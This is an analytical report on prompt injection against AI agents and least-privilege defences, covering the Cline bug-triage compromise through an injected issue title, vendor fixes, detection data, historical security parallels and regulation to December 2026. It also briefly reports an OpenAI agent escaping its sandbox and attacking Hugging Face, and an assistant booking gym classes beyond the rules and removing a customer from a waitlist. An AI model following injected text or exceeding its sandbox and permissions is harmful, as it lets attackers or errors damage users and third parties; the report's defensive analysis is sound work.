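In December 2025, Cline's developers set up Claude to sort the bug reports filed on GitHub, where they publish their code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands while reading one. The Hacker News (2026) blames a configuration that gave Claude excessive permissions. The job's stated permissions looked fairly safe, though, because they only allowed it to read the code and write to bug reports.

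The weak point was a cache, a store of files that the sorting job shared with Cline's nightly release process. The release process held the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. An attacker who took over the sorting job could tamper with the cache and gain control of the release process the next time it ran. Someone counting only the sorting job's capabilities might have missed this. As in the memory attacks that Xu and colleagues tested, something left behind by one session completed the combination of capabilities in another.

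The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company did not address his report until he went public on 9 February. By then an attacker had already tried to exploit the flaw. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a 28 January bug report with an injection in its title.

Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes of Khan's publication, but while replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the surviving credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. The release was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though automated systems probably made some of them.

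AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists Cline and its users among those harmed, and notes that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. The intruder could have run anything on several thousand computers, but chose OpenClaw, a legitimate and fairly harmless program. No defence limited the damage at that point. Afterwards Cline dropped the AI sorting job, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the company also stopped using long-lived publishing credentials.

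### What vendors changed

The twelve flaws on Willison's list give a rough picture of how vendors respond. The table shows each response as of the published accounts.

| Response | Products |
|---|---|
| Closed or narrowed the way out | GitLab Duo, Salesforce Agentforce, Claude Cowork, Claude's web-fetch tool |
| Released a fix without a published description of it | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) |
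| Listed the leak as a known issue and promised a fix | Google Antigravity |
| Relied on advice to users | Cursor, Supabase |
| No fix reported | GitHub's and Atlassian's connectors, Notion, Copilot Cowork |

None of these accounts describes retraining as the fix. They understate training's contribution, because companies retrain their models constantly and rarely link the result to a particular leak. But where the details of a repair are known, engineers changed what data the software would let out. Even Anthropic, which talks about defeating the trifecta, closed its two leaks this way.

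Most of these repairs blocked only the route that a researcher had demonstrated and left the three capabilities together. Claude Cowork, for example, can still read a malicious file, see private ones and act through connected services. Cline went further and stopped using an agent to sort bug reports. It could do so with little loss because automatic sorting was never part of what its customers bought, whereas a personal agent that stopped reading mail would be much less useful.

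Some responses do rely on models. *Canary*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a gate designed with the Cline case in mind that screens text before a more powerful agent sees it. Three cheap models without tools vote on whether the text is harmful, and the gate blocks the text if the result is unclear. In tests, the best trio missed 4 of 295 harmful inputs and blocked none of the 295 harmless ones. The harmful inputs came from existing collections, so an attacker who studied the gate would probably do better.

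Vendors also sometimes decide that nothing needs fixing. Rehberger's August attack on Claude Code's auto mode began with a request to summarise a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that it succeeded in up to 80% of attempts and that Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed. Willison later accepted that this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never treated the page's text as an order. The surroundings misled it instead. Willison and Rehberger recommend a sandbox and restricted network access.

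### Detections over time

Check Point reported in July 2026 that its detections of long malicious prompts had risen about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, while detections of short ones stayed about level. Check Point Research considers the rise consistent with prompt injection becoming a practical threat, since attackers hide injections in the long texts that agents read, such as web pages and documents.

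The stable figure for short prompts is some evidence that Check Point did not simply make its detector more sensitive. But the mix of long prompts may have changed as customers adopted agents, and an agent that reads whole web pages will also come across articles that quote injections as examples. The figures come from a company that sells protection against these attacks, cover only a few months, and do not show how many of the detected prompts would have worked.

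Google looked for prompt injections in an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. The number it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the absolute figure. It found only a few attempts at data theft, one of them clearly a website owner's experiment, and hardly any use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

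*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The researchers searched their main web archive, 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, added results from two other search services, and confirmed 15,387 injections. In the main archive, injections appeared on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. Website operators had planted 81% of the injections there, and only 2% came from outsiders in places such as comment sections. The most common type was an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers.

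Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing prompt injections. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. When the models could see the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

These counts are uncertain. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of the matches in the main archive. Most of the rejected matches were tutorials, code samples and other text about injection. A search for known phrases also misses injections that resemble social engineering. Neither scan covers email, so they can't measure how often strangers use messages to try to turn a personal agent against its user.

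Counts of researchers' findings have a different bias. Researchers tend to look for flaws in popular products, and for flaws that vendors will pay for. Google had listed data theft through Antigravity as a known issue, so reports of it earned no reward. Anthropic has published an unusually frank account of its own failures, which makes Claude look worse than products whose makers say less. Willison's list has nine flaws from the last eight months of 2025 and three from the first seven months of 2026, but the drop may only reflect what he had time to write about.

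### Willison's prediction of a disaster

In January 2026, Willison (2026) predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that coding agent security would have a "Challenger disaster" within the year. The comparison to the space shuttle that exploded in 1986 draws on an essay by Rehberger about the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to an unsafe practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. Willison's worst case was a worm, an injection that spreads by adding itself to the software packages its victims publish. He admitted that he makes a similar prediction every six months and that it keeps failing to come true.

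As of 5 December 2026, the prediction has failed again, though narrowly. He set no threshold, but a fair one would be an attack through a coding agent that costs millions of dollars or does damage on a similar scale. The closest case was Cline, where a prompt injection took over a coding agent and led to a tampered package being installed on thousands of machines. That is close to the worm he described, but the package did no serious harm and did not spread.

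Check Point describes two worms. One, called GlassWorm, copied itself into packages of agent tools across more than 150 code repositories, and the other embedded itself in Claude Code and similar programs. Both are part of a longer series of malicious software packages, and Check Point does not attribute their spread to prompt injection.

Willison reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox and accidentally attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the year's most dramatic incident, and there was no attacker behind it. Willison evidently did not count it as the disaster he had predicted, because in August he still hoped the rest of the year would prove him wrong.

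### Why there has been no very large loss

Better defences partly explain why there was no disaster in 2026, since the newest models resist most injections. But they can't be the whole explanation, because there was no disaster in 2025 either, when defences were weak. Products such as Copilot leaked data that year to anyone who sent the right email, yet Willison could still say in September that nobody had stolen millions of dollars this way.

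Attackers' lack of interest explains more. Google argues that criminals had little reason to use injections until recently, because injections were hard to carry out and the agents they hijacked were too unreliable. Criminals also have easier options. Check Point describes one group that collected login details for AI services from more than 30,000 files that people had accidentally left exposed online. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on a customer base of over 625,000 organisations, finds that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks and that evidence of entirely new types is limited. If lack of interest is the main reason, that is not very reassuring, because more capable agents with access to more accounts are more attractive targets. Google expects attempts to grow in scale and sophistication.

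Some smaller thefts are probably missing from the record because reporting is poor. Anthropic notes that once an injection has made an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. In PromptArmor's test of Copilot Cowork, the record of the agent's actions never displayed the malicious message. A victim might learn of the theft months later, or blame a stolen password. A loss of many millions seems less likely to stay secret, though investigators could fail to trace it to an agent.

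The quiet period is also short. If disasters of this kind happened at random, once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in the 18 months since Microsoft fixed EchoLeak would be e^(−1.5), or about 22%. The record therefore can't rule out a risk of that size, even before allowing for changes in how people use agents. Most of the record concerns programming tools and office assistants. Muse and dots have been available for less than three months, so criminals have had little time to attack either.

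## How least privilege fared in earlier computer systems

Muse and dots are too new to have much of a record, but least privilege, the principle behind the separation rules, is more than fifty years old. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in their 1975 paper "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems". Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces part of their list of design principles for a university course. Under least privilege, every program and user gets only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check when someone suspects misuse.

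The last principle on the list, psychological acceptability, requires protection to be easy enough that people apply it correctly out of habit. It can conflict with least privilege, because a program with few privileges has to ask for more whenever its work changes, and too many requests cause approval fatigue.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to refuse any access that was not explicitly permitted. A mistake in a list of permitted actions will usually block something legitimate, and somebody will complain, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. An action classifier that looks for dangerous actions and allows the rest also tends to fail by letting things through unnoticed.

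### Windows User Account Control

Windows NT offered limited accounts from its first release in 1993, but most people worked as administrators. Fathi reports in *User Account Control* that 75% of Windows machines in 2008 had a single account with full administrator rights. Developers wrote programs that assumed those rights, which made limited accounts even less practical.

Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007, tried to break this circle with User Account Control (UAC), which ran programs with limited rights even when an administrator started them. If a program needed more rights, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve. Ordinary programs had no access to the dimmed screen, so malicious software could not click the prompt or draw over it.

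*Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (Route Fifty, October 2008) reported figures from Ben Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for User Account Control (UAC), which prompts users to approve actions that need administrator rights. In Vista's first months, 775,312 different programs triggered prompts, and prompts appeared in half of all sessions. By August 2008 the number of programs had fallen 78%, to 168,149, and after Vista's first service pack prompts appeared in a third of sessions. People install less software as a computer gets older, which may explain some of the drop, but many developers had also rewritten their programs to need fewer rights.

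The prompts were much less effective at making users check what they approved. Consumers with administrator accounts approved 89% of them in the original Vista and 91% after the service pack. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain in any detail why a prompt appeared. Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts, so Microsoft was partly to blame for users' habit of clicking through them.

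UAC therefore improved software even though few people read the prompts. This worked because most offending programs were easy to fix. A program that saved its settings in a system folder could save them in the user's own folder instead and work exactly as before. A personal agent that writes to strangers has no such fix, because writing to strangers is part of its job.

Microsoft relaxed the default User Account Control setting in Windows 7, less than three years after Vista's launch. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, from January 2009, describes four settings, of which only the strictest kept Vista's behaviour. By default, Windows no longer prompted users when they changed Windows settings. Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that Windows silently gave administrator rights to many of its own components, provided they had the right signature and were in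 a protected folder. Other software could exploit this by injecting code into one of Windows' own programs.

Microsoft did refuse one popular request, to let users exempt programs of their choice from the prompts. Russinovich writes that developers would have added their own programs to the exempt list instead of fixing them.

Microsoft originally hoped to make UAC a security boundary, a barrier that software with limited rights could not cross, but dropped that goal because of usability and compatibility with older programs. It later tried again with a successor, Administrator protection. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* calls the feature "a new security boundary" and promises that no program will gain administrator rights without the user's approval. Microsoft included it in an October 2025 update, withdrew it, and began releasing it again in August 2026, almost twenty years after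 Vista. By then, according to Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), the feature was off by default and "not classified as a formal security boundary".

### Android's permissions

From its launch in 2008, Android showed users a list of permissions before installing an app, and they could accept the whole list or go without the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether this worked. In September and October 2011, they surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others choose and install apps in a laboratory.

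Only 17% of the survey respondents and 17% of the laboratory participants paid attention to permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that permissions existed. Just 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. The list was of some use, since 20% of the laboratory participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect others by warning them in reviews.

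In 2015, Android 6.0 replaced the list of permissions that users accepted at installation with requests at the time of use. Lake (2015) told developers in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions* that users could now refuse a permission or revoke it later. The change also helped developers, because people could install an app without first accepting the list, and an update that needed new permissions no longer had to wait for approval. Easier installation may have helped win support for the stronger protection.

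Android's runtime permission model applied only to apps that developers had updated for it, and *DPerm* (2017) describes the necessary changes as non-trivial. The paper also cites an estimate that about a third of apps had more permissions than they needed under the old system.

People will refuse permission requests when they have a real choice, rather than approving everything by reflex. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), a field study, found that 95% of participants blocked at least one request and that the average denial rate was 60%. Vista users, by contrast, had approved about 90% of their prompts. The rates probably differ because a request for the phone's location is easier to understand than a request for administrator rights, and refusing it often leaves the app usable.

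But Android normally asked only the first time an app wanted a permission, and the same study found that this went against the user's wishes about one time in seven. People's answers depended on what they were doing as well as which app was asking. An agent that asked only once about each new correspondent would have the same weakness, because someone who lets it haggle with a seller has not agreed to everything it might later tell that seller.

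Google has since tightened some permissions. For example, Android 11 added permissions that last for one use, as *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* (2019) describes. But once a user has granted an app one permission, an update can still add others from the same group without asking. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) confirmed this on Android 16 in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*. Of about 2.2 million apps for which the researchers had several versions, 17% had at some point added a permission from a group they already used. These apps could have gained access silently, but they wouldn't always have done so, because some users would have refused the first permission.

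Akanji and colleagues describe an app that reads text messages to pick up login codes. An update could let it send messages too without prompting the user, because Google groups the two permissions to reduce prompt fatigue. The same problem would arise if a mail connector that could at first only read mail later gained the ability to send it and the old approval carried over. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 against remembering the result of a permission check when the permissions behind it might change.

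### Chromium's two rules

Chromium's engineers avoided asking users at all. Their Rule of 2, set out in *Chromium Docs*, allows code to have at most two of three properties: it handles untrustworthy input, it is written in an unsafe programming language, and it runs with high privilege. In an unsafe language, such as C++, a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite the program's memory. The rule, which inspired the name of Meta's, dates from 2019, according to Willison (2025).

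Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* explains that the security team generally won't approve new code that handles untrusted input, is written in an unsafe language and runs with high privilege. To comply, an engineer can rewrite the code in a safe language, move it into a sandbox or prove that the input comes from a trusted source. The team makes exceptions for a few well-tested components, and some older code still breaks the rule, including the part that handles networking on Windows. The team tries to prevent new violations first and removes old ones over time. It removed one by replacing a C++ component that read a common data format with one written in Rust, a safe language.

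Despite the similar names, this rule requires giving up much less than Meta's does. No user wants a browser component to be written in an unsafe language, and engineers can rewrite it in Rust without changing the pages the browser displays. All three capabilities in Meta's rule are useful to the customer, so an agent without one of them is a different product.

Chromium's other protection, site isolation, gives each site its own processes and keeps most of other sites' private data out of them. Browsers had moved web pages into sandboxed processes about ten years earlier, but pages from different sites could still share one. An attacker's page that took over its process could therefore read data from a bank's page in the same process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that the change took almost 450,000 lines of code. Site isolation increased Chrome's memory use by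 9% to 13% and page load time by less than 2.25%.

Google had begun work on site isolation to contain ordinary browser bugs. Then, in January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that read off-limits memory by exploiting the way processors guess ahead. A web page could do this without any bug in the browser, so Google could not simply fix the flaw. Reis and colleagues concluded that software checks inside a shared process could no longer keep sites apart. Google was able to turn on site isolation for desktop users that July because its engineers had already spent years preparing.

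Security researchers make much the same argument for limits outside the model. Google's experience shows that a company will accept that argument when the new boundary uses some extra memory but takes nothing away from the user.

Even so, Google compromised by separating whole sites, such as example.com, instead of their individual subdomains, because up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that finer separation would have broken. Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) reports that Android phones later got the protection only for sites where users enter passwords. Google strengthened it on desktop computers in the same release.

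### Office macros and payment cards

Macros are small programs inside Office documents, and criminals have long used them to spread malicious software. The Melissa virus spread this way in 1999. Later versions of Office disabled macros by default but showed a button to enable them, so attackers put instructions to click it in their documents. From 2016, companies could block macros in files from the internet, but Microsoft did not block them by default until 2022.

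The new default removed the button. A user who needs a macro from the internet has to open the file's properties and unblock it there, and companies can exempt sources they trust. Microsoft announced the change in February 2022, suspended it in early July after complaints and resumed it later that month with clearer instructions. Attackers moved to other kinds of file, such as disc images and shortcuts, which the block did not cover. Most of the repairs to AI agents after researchers' reports have likewise closed one route and left others open.

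The move from magnetic stripes to chips on payment cards is the loosest example of least privilege, but it shows what happens when the party that bears a loss changes. A magnetic stripe gives a shop the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which gives the shop's terminal what it needs for one purchase but can't be used to make a duplicate.

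American banks and shops each had little reason to pay for the switch to chip cards while the other might do it first. On 1 October 2015, the main card networks changed their rules so that the loss from a counterfeit card generally fell on whichever of the two had not adopted chips, which for shops meant installing new terminals. Britain had made a similar change in 2005.

The card networks extended their deadline for petrol stations until 2021 because pumps were expensive to replace. Most American banks issued chip cards without requiring a PIN, so a thief could still use a stolen card in a shop. Much of the fraud moved online, where a card number works without the chip.

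### The five histories compared

Each delay in the table starts from an early sign that people knew of the risk and that better protection was possible. Other starting dates are defensible and would change some of the figures by years.

| | Delay before default protection | Who paid | Did users see it? | What triggered it | Later weakened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User Account Control** | About 13 years, from Windows NT's limited accounts to Vista | Developers and users | Yes, constantly at first | Malicious software, and programs that assumed administrator rights | Yes, in Windows 7 |
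| **Android permissions at time of use** | 7 years from Android's launch; 3 from the publication of the study by Felt and colleagues | Developers | Yes, occasionally | No single event; the old list had failed | Partly undermined by permission groups; tightened elsewhere |
| **Chrome's site isolation** | About 10 years from the first sandboxed pages | Google, and users through memory | Hardly | Spectre | No; later strengthened, but partial on phones |
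| **Blocking internet macros** | 23 years from Melissa | Companies that relied on macros | Only when it blocked a file | Years of attacks through attachments | Suspended for a few weeks, then restored |
| **Chip cards in US shops** | About 10 years after Britain's liability shift | Shops and banks | Yes, at every checkout | The networks' liability deadline | Extensions for petrol stations; usually no PIN |

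Visibility to users does not alone explain which protections lasted. Site isolation lasted and users hardly noticed it, while Microsoft weakened UAC, which they saw all the time. But chip cards stayed even though shoppers noticed them at every purchase, and Android's permission requests, which are also visible, have lasted longer than Vista's default UAC setting did.

A better explanation looks at whoever can loosen the rule. Let c be what the rule costs that person or company in a year, E the expected yearly loss it prevents, and s the share of that loss they would bear themselves. They have a financial reason to keep the rule only if

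s × E > c

Suppose a rule prevents $100 of theft per customer each year but costs the company $5 per customer in lost sales. The company gains from keeping the rule only if it would otherwise bear more than 5% of those losses, though the rule is worth having for customers either way.

Site isolation was little burden to keep once Google had built it. The card networks made shops bear more of the losses from fraud without making fraud any more common. Microsoft received the complaints about User Account Control (UAC) prompts, while its customers bore most of the damage from malicious software, so it had reason to reduce the prompts. Its treatment of Office macros fits this pattern less well. Microsoft withdrew its block on macros after complaints but restored it within weeks, although its customers still bore most of the losses. It may have had a commercial reason to restore the block, because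 the large companies that buy Office also suffer the attacks.

### The counterexample of SELinux

SELinux is a harder test because it has most of the features security engineers recommend. It adds fixed rules to the Linux kernel about which files and services each program may use, and those rules still apply to a hijacked web server. There are no approval prompts, and on a well-configured machine nobody notices it. The US National Security Agency released it in 2000, and Red Hat turned it on by default in its business version of Linux in 2005.

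SELinux is fixed and invisible, but many administrators still switch it off. They usually do so because a program fails after an installation or a change of settings, and the error message doesn't make clear that SELinux is responsible. Writing a proper exception takes some knowledge of its rules, whereas a single command stops it from enforcing any of them. The program then works, and the administrator may never get round to turning SELinux back on.

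In the inequality, c is high for the administrator that afternoon because the website is down and people are waiting. The loss that SELinux prevents is uncertain and may fall on someone else. The administrator has the strongest reason to remove the protection and can do so at once.

Android uses the same technology and provides similar protection, but an ordinary owner cannot turn it off when an app fails. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018) explains that a phone loads the rules when it starts and enforces them in the core of the operating system, and that the rules cannot change while the phone runs. Google and the phone's manufacturer resolve conflicts before they sell the phone.

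Least privilege therefore seems to last when software can comply and still do what people want, and when the people inconvenienced by the restriction either cannot easily switch it off or would suffer the consequences if they did. The separation of passwords in Muse and dots meets these conditions well. A limit on sending mail to strangers does not, because it interferes with the agent's work, and the vendor can quickly relax it while the user bears the harm if mail is stolen.

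### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers could divide these earlier systems along existing boundaries. Web standards already defined the few ways pages from different sites may communicate, so Google knew where to separate them, though building the separation took years. Operating systems have similar boundaries between programs. When a user chains several programs together, each has its own memory and passes on only its output.

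Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* and found that agents mostly lack such boundaries. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. The researchers propose giving each tool call only the data it needs, with explicit channels for input and output. They expect a permission system for agents to cause the same approval fatigue as the one on phones.

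Their proposal works best when someone can say in advance what a task needs. A weather tool, for example, doesn't need the user's email. But suppose a user asks whether they can get to a friend's wedding. The agent may need the invitation, the work calendar, an airline's message and the bank balance, and it may not know it needs the last two until it has read the invitation. The user wants a personal agent because it can combine these sources. A narrow channel also protects less when a language model is at the other end.

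Several of the older protections also addressed an easier problem. Russinovich points out that malicious software with limited rights can still steal or delete all of a user's data. UAC was meant to protect the system, and site isolation protects one website's data from other websites. Neither stops a program from misusing data that the user has deliberately given it. Android's permissions come closer to doing so, but they too control what an app can access more than what it does with that access.

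In other ways, agents have better prospects. Developers have trained models to resist injections with some success, whereas a browser process can't be trained to resist Spectre. Vendors can also change a default for all their users within days, while American shops had to replace millions of card terminals. A company could therefore impose stricter limits on its agent much faster than the card networks or Microsoft did, though it could also remove them just as fast.

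Five chosen cases cannot show how often security rules survive, because these are famous protections with good records, and a rule that a company quietly abandoned during development would leave little trace. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies that built the protections. The explanation based on who can loosen a rule came from these same five cases, so the fact that it also fits SELinux, another well-known example, supports it only modestly.

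The delays are still a warning against judging too early. The median in the table is about ten years, counting Android's delay from its launch. Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, a little over four years ago. Even if strict separation is missing from the default settings of personal agents today, default protections for administrator rights, shared browser processes and macros were also missing four years after people knew the risk.

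## What laws, standards and liability rules require

It may not be up to vendors how long agents ship without strict separation by default. A legislature could require separation, and a bank or insurer could achieve much the same by refusing to cover losses without it. As of December 2026, none of the main European or American laws that apply to personal agents names the three capabilities or forbids combining them. Several of these laws require a level of security that separation would help a company reach. Only official guidance and industry papers recommend separation outright, and companies are free to ignore them.

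Technical standards are voluntary on their own, but they bind a company once a statute, a regulator or a contract refers to them.

### European Union law

Article 15 contains the AI Act's main cybersecurity duty, which is that high-risk AI systems must resist outsiders who try to change their use or output by exploiting weaknesses. Prompt injection fits that description, although the Act never mentions it. The provider may choose the method of defence. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such systems, and it warns of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A supervised agent with all three capabilities could therefore comply.

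These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. According to the trade association Leaseurope (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Even then, most personal agents will fall outside the duties, because "high-risk" covers listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Sorting family mail is not a listed use, but the same agent would probably qualify if an employer used it to rank job applicants. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, notes that the delay does not cover the transparency duty for AI systems that deal directly with people. An agent that negotiates with a seller may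 therefore have to disclose that it is an AI, but that duty doesn't limit what it can send.

The Cyber Resilience Act gives capability separation a better legal basis. It covers software sold in the EU and the remote processing it depends on. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and the main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products must then come with secure default settings, expose as little as possible to attack and limit the damage from an incident. A mail connector that can read but not send exposes less to attack than one that can do both.

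But each manufacturer applies these duties based on its own risk assessment, so a company could argue that a good classifier is enough. It is also debatable how far the Act applies to an agent that runs almost entirely in its vendor's cloud. Open-source software that nobody sells is mostly exempt, so the Act may not cover OpenClaw.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It also requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data needed for each purpose. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must prove its security measures were appropriate, though a breach alone does not prove they were inadequate. As separated designs get better and cheaper, a vendor whose agent sent a customer's files to a stranger will find it harder to explain why it had not built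 in a fixed limit to prevent this.

### NIST and American law

The United States has no general statute on the security of AI agents. Most federal work on it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards but does not regulate private companies. Its recent documents use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to make the change. NIST's AI centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

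National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) dates the start of NIST's programme on agents to 17 February. One of the programme's first documents, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what actions it will need to take. This problem arises, for example, when an agent is working out whether its user can get to a friend's wedding.

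NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post informed by the comments NIST received, recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow, short-lived credentials. It criticises the common practice of giving an agent the user's own login. It also warns that relying too heavily on human approval leads to fatigue, which attackers already exploit by flooding people with login requests until someone taps "approve". One suggested remedy is a plan, like a pilot's flight plan, that the user approves in advance.

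*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October, and fuller guidance is still to come. Better identity controls would make hijacked agents easier to trace and stolen credentials less useful but, like hidden passwords, they do little to stop a stranger's email from hijacking an agent.

A different NIST project could come closer to requiring separation. Federal agencies must apply controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to their own systems, and the catalogue includes separation of duties, least privilege and information flow enforcement. NIST is writing overlays that adapt the catalogue to particular technologies, and an overlay for agents could require separation in the government's own agents. For now, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October, lists single agents and groups of agents only as proposed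 use cases, and it outlines an overlay only for predictive AI.

Two other recent documents add little on separation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) is a draft taxonomy open for comment until 18 December. In a bulletin, NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agents and the matching defences, but the taxonomy's purpose is to settle vocabulary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains ten voluntary practices concerning agents that break out of their limits during training or testing. Its definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an attacker, so it does not cover successful prompt injections.

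State and federal lawmakers have paid more attention to who is liable for harm caused by an AI system than to how its maker should build it. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI products. In American design-defect cases, the injured person often has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A rival agent that handled mail well while holding back every message addressed to an unknown recipient would be useful evidence of such a design.

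The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a new statute. It polices deceptive claims, so a company that promises its agent always asks before sending mail must make sure it does. The FTC can also treat poor security as unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against the laboratory company LabMD because the order demanded reasonable security without saying what LabMD had to do. That decision gives the FTC a reason to specify what its orders require. After a large theft, it could order one vendor to put a fixed limit on outgoing mail, which would legally require that vendor to separate capabilities.

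### Advice from security agencies

Official guidance is much closer to the separation rules than any statute is. David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards that limit what a system can do. He also passes on an "attractively simple" rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

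Under this rule, an email assistant handling a stranger's message cannot search the user's files or send mail in the user's name, because the stranger cannot do either. This is stricter than the Rule of Two, which would let the assistant do one of the two.

David C ties his advice to a voluntary baseline standard from the European standards body ETSI. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He sees the matter as urgent because he fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s. Those attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

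On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, announced guidance it had written with five other agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out connecting a personal agent to anyone's main inbox.

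The guidance also recommends dividing the work among an orchestrator, a reader and an actuator, with clear boundaries and permissions that expire. Cheng and Tsao tested a similar division on OpenClaw. Under the guidance, a person should approve actions for which a mistake would have serious consequences, such as sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. OpenAI's agents follow a written confirmation policy at their own discretion, which would fall short of that recommendation.

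Yet the same document recommends filters for injected text and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run. For moderate-risk actions, it allows agreement among several agents to replace human approval. A vendor could therefore cite the document to support either strict separation or a classifier. A regulator who wanted to enforce the guidance would have to choose between these measures, which it presents as overlapping layers.

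In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) extended the advice to individuals after an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It told them to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and have a person review what they do, which is nearly the opposite of how Muse and dots are sold.

Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. Under it, organisations should limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, define points at which a person must approve significant actions, and monitor the agent after deployment. A company could follow the framework without separating the three capabilities.

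In March 2026, Chinese authorities reportedly warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. For the staff affected, this works much like a ban, though it applies to a program rather than a combination of capabilities. China's industry ministry also circulated advice for OpenClaw users that included least privilege, isolation and confirmation before the agent deletes files or sends data.

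### Industry papers

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, names the lethal trifecta and cites Meta's rule in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). It describes a ban on combining all three capabilities as one proposed mitigation, which may be useful in higher-risk cases while resistance to prompt injection is still maturing. Its example is an email agent, and the remedies are much the same as those Meta proposed for Email-Bot.

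The brief presents this as an option but adds that restricting an agent may make it less usable. Its other recommendations include sandboxes, limits on outgoing network traffic, vetted tools and confirmation before irreversible actions. According to the brief, fixed controls alone are unlikely to balance security and usefulness well, so it also recommends classifiers. It adds that approval prompts may create only an illusion of oversight.

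OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of common software flaws many security teams use, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list begins with the hijacking of an agent's goals and also covers tool misuse, privilege abuse and poisoned memory. It recommends least privilege, isolation, human approval of high-impact actions, and "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than the job needs. The list is not legally binding, but courts and regulators often look to industry practice when deciding what was reasonable.

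| Text | Status in December 2026 | Is separation named? | Are approval or monitoring accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
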